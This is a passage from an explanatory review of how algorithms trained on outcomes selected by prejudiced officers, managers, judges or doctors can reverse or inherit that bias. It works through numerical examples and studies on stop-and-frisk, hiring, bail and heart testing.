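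They repeat this with different pairs of thresholds. The degree of bias, τ, is the threshold for white people minus the threshold for Black people. Under every pair, half of the people in the data are searched, but the Black share of searches varies from 80 to 95 percent. For comparison, the NYCLU's figures imply that about 84 percent of stops of Black or white people between 2003 and 2013 were of Black people.

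Rambachan and Roth rank everyone by predicted risk and plot the fraction of Black people who are in the top half. As τ rises, this fraction falls for the algorithm that predicts Y among the people searched (bias reversal) and rises for the algorithms that predict S and Y·S (bias inheritance).

### How much the simulation adds

These results illustrate the theorems but do not test whether police officers behave as the model assumes, because Rambachan and Roth generate the searches by applying the model's rule, with one risk threshold for each race. The real data mainly supply the relation between the stated reasons and contraband. If the reasons did not help to predict contraband, undoing searches would not produce the selection on hidden information that Theorem 1 relies on. The simulation suggests that the effect can be visible with real characteristics, a limited number of records and an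 ordinary regression.

The stated reasons, however, are an imperfect substitute for what an officer noticed. Officers record them after the stop, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence that officers follow "scripts of suspicion" to justify stops. The NYCLU found that officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason in 44 percent of stops. An officer who has just found drugs may also be more likely to report signs of a drug deal, which would make the reasons look more informative than they were before the search. The stated reasons also explain only the stop, so they omit what the officer learned between the stop and the search.

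The simulation also starts from searches that officers had already made. Rambachan and Roth can treat a searched person as unsearched, but they cannot add searches, because nobody knows what the people whom officers let go were carrying. Even when they train on "everyone", the data include only people whom real officers chose to search, perhaps with different standards for each race. Their τ therefore measures only the prejudice they add to the records and leaves out any prejudice in the officers' original decisions.

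Unlike Theorem 1, the simulation also moves both groups' thresholds. Half of the people must always count as searched, so more searches of Black people mean fewer searches of white people. This raises the threshold for white people, which the theorem holds fixed. The higher threshold should also raise white people's predicted risk, which pushes Black people out of the top half of the ranking.

The four-type example shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose two groups of equal size both face a threshold of 0.20. The officer searches half of each group, and the algorithm trained on the searches predicts 0.325 for both. If the threshold falls to 0.10 for one group and rises to 0.40 for the other, the officer still searches half of all the people, but the predictions become 0.25 for the first group and 0.45 for the second. Only 0.075 of this 0.20 gap comes from the extra searches of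 the disfavoured group, and the other 0.125 comes from the stricter standard for searching the other group. Rambachan and Roth's plot combines the two effects, so it does not show how strong the effect in Theorem 1 would be alone.

Other studies have examined whether real officers search the riskiest people first. If they do, hit rates should rise when officers search fewer people. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) looks at Chicago and Philadelphia in 2020, when frisks dropped sharply during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Hit rates generally rose, as the threshold model predicts.

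The wider evidence is mixed. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, found that as frisks fell between 2019 and 2023, the hit rate for guns rose in almost all the cities they studied. The hit rate for all contraband, which is closer to Rambachan and Roth's label, rose little. They also review comparisons between officers. In Florida, officers who searched more people had lower hit rates, which fits the model. Texas highway troopers had about the same hit rates however often they searched, and in Harris County, Texas, officers who searched more white and Hispanic drivers had higher hit rates for them. Officers may differ in skill, so we cannot infer from these comparisons what one officer would find after lowering the threshold for a search. But if an officer's hit rate stayed flat as the officer searched more of a group, an algorithm trained on those searches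 would not become more favourable to the group, and if the hit rate rose, the algorithm would inherit the bias.

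## Studies that limit or complicate the result

Bias reversal also depends on assumptions that Rambachan and Roth list: correctly recorded outcomes, a taste-based discriminator, and no correction for selection. The studies closest to their work drop one of these assumptions or address a different question about the algorithm, but do not dispute the proof of Theorem 1.

### Label bias

Label bias can cancel bias reversal, but only if it gets worse as prejudice grows. In the earlier hiring example, raising the threshold for Black applicants from 0.4 to 0.6 raises their prediction from 0.6 to 0.7. Suppose the manager also writes the performance reviews and records one in five successful Black employees as failures at either threshold. The predictions drop to 0.48 and 0.56, but the higher threshold still produces the higher prediction. If the manager misrecords successes this way only at the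 higher threshold, the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.56, and the algorithm inherits the bias. This case seems more realistic, since a manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants may well also judge Black employees more harshly.

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel argue that almost every algorithm in use has some label bias. Their examples include arrests, used as a stand-in for crime, and hospital records, which often show who cost the most to treat instead of who is sickest.

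They also show that label bias can make extra information harmful. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood will then predict arrests more accurately but crime less accurately.

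This weakens Rambachan and Roth's suggestion that letting an algorithm use race may reduce discrimination. The suggestion is reasonable if the label is accurate, but if the label is arrest, and police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, using race could distort the algorithm's predictions just as using neighbourhood does.

### Stereotypes and poor judgement

Taste-based discrimination against a group in hiring raises an algorithm's predictions for that group because it makes the manager choosier about the group's members. Other kinds of discrimination can instead make the manager choose badly among them.

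The manager with a threshold of 0.4 hires the best three of the four types, which produces a prediction of 0.6. Suppose confident applicants are the strongest type, and this manager comes to see confident Black applicants as arrogant and rejects them. The remaining hires have chances of success of 0.4 and 0.6, so the prediction drops to 0.5. The manager now hires fewer Black applicants, and the algorithm also becomes less favourable to them.

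A manager can have the same effect by judging one group less accurately. Suppose white and Black applicants are equally able, and a manager hires half of each group. The manager hires the better half of the white applicants but cannot judge the ability of Black applicants, so chooses among them at random. The prediction is then 0.7 for white applicants but only 0.5 for Black applicants.

### Correcting for selection

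In the proof of Theorem 1, the algorithm's prediction is the true average, E[Y | X, R], plus a term for selection on the officer's private information. Fully correcting for selection would remove the second term, and bias reversal would disappear because the true average does not depend on the officer's prejudice, τ. In the police example, the prediction would be 0.20 for both groups at every level of prejudice. Bias inheritance would disappear too, because the algorithm would estimate Y for everyone instead of using S or Y·S as a substitute.

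Many corrections cannot achieve this, because they assume that selection depends only on recorded facts. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) makes this assumption, as does *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which studies repeated decisions. Methods of this kind estimate the missing outcomes from people with similar records, or give more weight to kinds of people who are scarce in the data. In the police example everyone has the same record, so if officers search a group's members only at the highest risk, the corrected prediction for that group is still 0.45. Bias reversal can occur only when the assumption is false, because when it is true the officer's private information is useless.

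Without any assumption about selection, the data generally give a range instead of a single answer. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out such ranges for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the police example. When τ is 0, officers search a quarter of the group and find contraband on 45 percent of those searched. The other three quarters could all be innocent or all be carrying contraband, so the true share carrying contraband could be anywhere from 0.1125 to 0.8625. When τ is 0.20, the range narrows to between 0.1625 and 0.6625, and when τ is 0.40, officers search everyone and the share is exactly 0.20. The algorithm trained on Y·S predicts the bottom of each range because it treats every unsearched person as innocent.

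In medicine, private information can matter a great deal. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would then get a stent or bypass. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Among tested patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, they did worse than guessing at predicting serious heart problems within 30 days, scoring 0.381 to 0.478.

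Schubert and colleagues' explanation closely resembles the mechanism in Theorem 1. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for the test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore look like a sign of danger. The comparison is imperfect because the outcome to be predicted differed between the two groups of patients. But models trained on heart problems that show up clearly on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome is probably not the whole explanation.

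### Bail judges in New York

Comparing strict and lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, can also help correct for private information. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used such a comparison to study an algorithm that recommends whom to release before trial. They trained it on defendants whom New York City judges had released, without using race, ethnicity or gender as inputs. They compared its recommendations for white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

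If one judge released nearly everyone, the rate of misconduct among that judge's defendants would be close to the true average for all defendants, because chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. No judge in New York was that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues compared 268 judges across 595,186 cases and extended the trend among the more lenient ones to a release rate of 100 percent, separately for each race. The method works without a theory of how judges decide, but only if the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.

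At the city's average release rate of 73 percent, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The overall gap was 10.4 points, partly because estimated misconduct potential was 43.6 percent among Black defendants and 34.6 percent among white defendants. These estimates count new arrests as misconduct, so any bias in policing affects them too.

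The 7.9-point gap does not contradict Theorem 1, although it looks like "bias in, bias out". The theorem concerns how predictions for one group change with the judges' prejudice, while the gap is a difference between two groups under the judges New York actually had. Bail resembles hiring in that a prejudiced judge releases only those Black defendants who seem especially safe. An algorithm trained on the released defendants' outcomes would underestimate the risk of other Black defendants with similar files. The gap could therefore exist alongside bias reversal, and could even have been wider if the judges had been less prejudiced. The theorem does not guarantee this, because the algorithm did not use race.

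In *Hiring as Exploration*, conventional algorithms selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than human screeners did, but this too is not a comparison between levels of prejudice.

In a later article, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trace the gap in bail to the algorithm's inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants with the same misconduct potential to have a prior felony conviction. Past bias by police and prosecutors could produce such a difference. An algorithm that uses convictions to predict risk will tend to give Black defendants higher scores as a result.

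Their remedy is to adjust the inputs before training. For each input, they estimate the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, using the comparison of judges to account for the missing outcomes. They subtract that difference from the values for Black defendants and train the algorithm on the adjusted inputs. A linear algorithm trained this way has no average gap between Black and white defendants with the same potential. However, the adjustment uses race explicitly, so it could face a legal challenge.

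In the September 2024 manuscript of the article, a conventional algorithm gives Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those it gives white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new method removes this gap and reduces the average squared error by 12.1 percent. Correcting for selection without adjusting the inputs reduces the error by 12.5 percent but barely changes the gap.

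That last finding matters for Theorem 1, in which prejudice affects predictions only through selection. However prejudiced New York's judges were, selection seems to have done little to help or harm Black defendants relative to white ones, and the unequal inputs mattered much more.

### Fairness adjustments that fail outside the data

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, had already argued that selected data can produce "bias in, bias out". They studied developers who try to make an algorithm fair by giving each group its own cut-off, so that it wrongly flags the same share of innocent people in every group. The developers can check these shares only for people in their data, but the algorithm will apply to everyone.

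If selection depends only on recorded facts, each person's risk score is correct. But the mix of scores in the data may differ from the mix in the population, and it may differ more for one group than for another.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 innocent people, of whom 900 have a low risk score, 90 a high score and 10 a very high score. The police stop everyone in the disfavoured group, but only people with high or very high scores in the other group. The developer wants to flag 10 percent of the innocent people in each group's data. In the disfavoured group, that means the 100 people with high or very high scores. The other group's data include only the 100 innocent people who were stopped, so the developer flags just the 10 with very high scores.

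When the city applies these cut-offs to everyone, it wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent people in the disfavoured group and 1 percent in the other. If the police had used their stricter standard for both groups, the figure would have been 1 percent in each, so prejudice has harmed the disfavoured group even though every risk score is correct.

Kallus and Zhou looked for this effect in New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained an algorithm to predict who was carrying an illegal weapon, and chose cut-offs that wrongly targeted 11 percent of the innocent people of each race in the records. They estimated that across the city, the same cut-offs would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent white people, 14 percent of Black people, 15 percent of Black Hispanic people and 20 percent of white Hispanic people. In another version, they also equalised the share of guilty people who escaped detection,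 at 20 percent in the records. They estimated that across the city, 22 percent of guilty white people and 15 percent of guilty Black people would escape detection.

Kallus and Zhou estimated these error rates by assuming that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled everyone else, even in the officers' reasons for suspicion. Most New Yorkers give an officer no such reason, so the rates are not realistic for the city. They mainly show what happens when police make far more stops in some precincts than in others.

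The argument is compatible with Theorem 1, which allows for cases where prejudice does not change the scores, as happens when selection depends only on recorded facts. The corollary about automated searches holds the cut-off fixed, but in this argument it moves with the data. Kallus and Zhou also give their algorithm the officers' stated reasons for each stop, which Rambachan and Roth withhold from theirs.

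Setting a separate cut-off for each group could also cancel bias reversal where it occurs. Suppose prejudice lowers every risk score in a group by the same amount. A developer who wants to flag a fixed share of the group's innocent people will lower the cut-off by that amount, and the group will lose the advantage of its lower scores. Developers also cannot rely on equal results within their data, because Valdrighi and colleagues prove, for three common measures of fairness, that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the population.

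### Which algorithm earns a firm more

Bias reversal in hiring makes predictions less accurate, which can cost an employer money. Jin compares two algorithms that a firm could use to screen applicants from a disfavoured group. One learns from the outcomes of past hires (bias reversal), and the other predicts the prejudiced manager's decisions (bias inheritance). The firm itself is not prejudiced. It gains v_q from each qualified hire, loses v_u from each unqualified one, and hires anyone whose score implies a profit. If π is the share of applicants who are qualified, the main result requires that

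v_u(1 − π) > v_q π.

Jin shows that if the firm would lose money by hiring everyone, the algorithm with bias reversal and the one with bias inheritance are equally profitable at exactly one level of prejudice. The algorithm with bias reversal earns more below that level, and the one with bias inheritance earns more above it.

In the earlier hiring example, for instance, half of the applicants with the same file would succeed. In his simulations, Jin sets the gain from a good hire at 5 and the loss from a bad one at 6, so the firm hires anyone with a score above 6/11, or about 0.55. With these values, hiring everyone with this file would lose an average of 0.5 per applicant.

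| Manager's threshold | Score based on past hires' outcomes | Firm's profit per applicant | Score based on manager's decisions | Firm's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the manager was strongly prejudiced, an algorithm trained on past hires' outcomes gives inflated scores, and the firm hires too many people who fail. An algorithm trained on the manager's decisions gives low scores, so the firm avoids those losses. At the extreme, though, it avoids them by rejecting the whole group, and makes no profit.

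The proof also requires that, when prejudice is high, the applicants whom only the first algorithm would accept are not too likely to be qualified. Jin knows of no continuous distribution that violates this condition, but has not proved that it always holds.

A more important limit is that the firm in Jin's model takes the scores at face value. A better file raises an applicant's score under either algorithm, so both rank applicants in the same order. Profits differ only because the firm's cut-off falls at a different place in that order. A firm that checked the scores against the performance of its own hires could move the cut-off and earn the same from either algorithm. But if the scores led it to reject everyone in the group, it would have no hires from that group to check.
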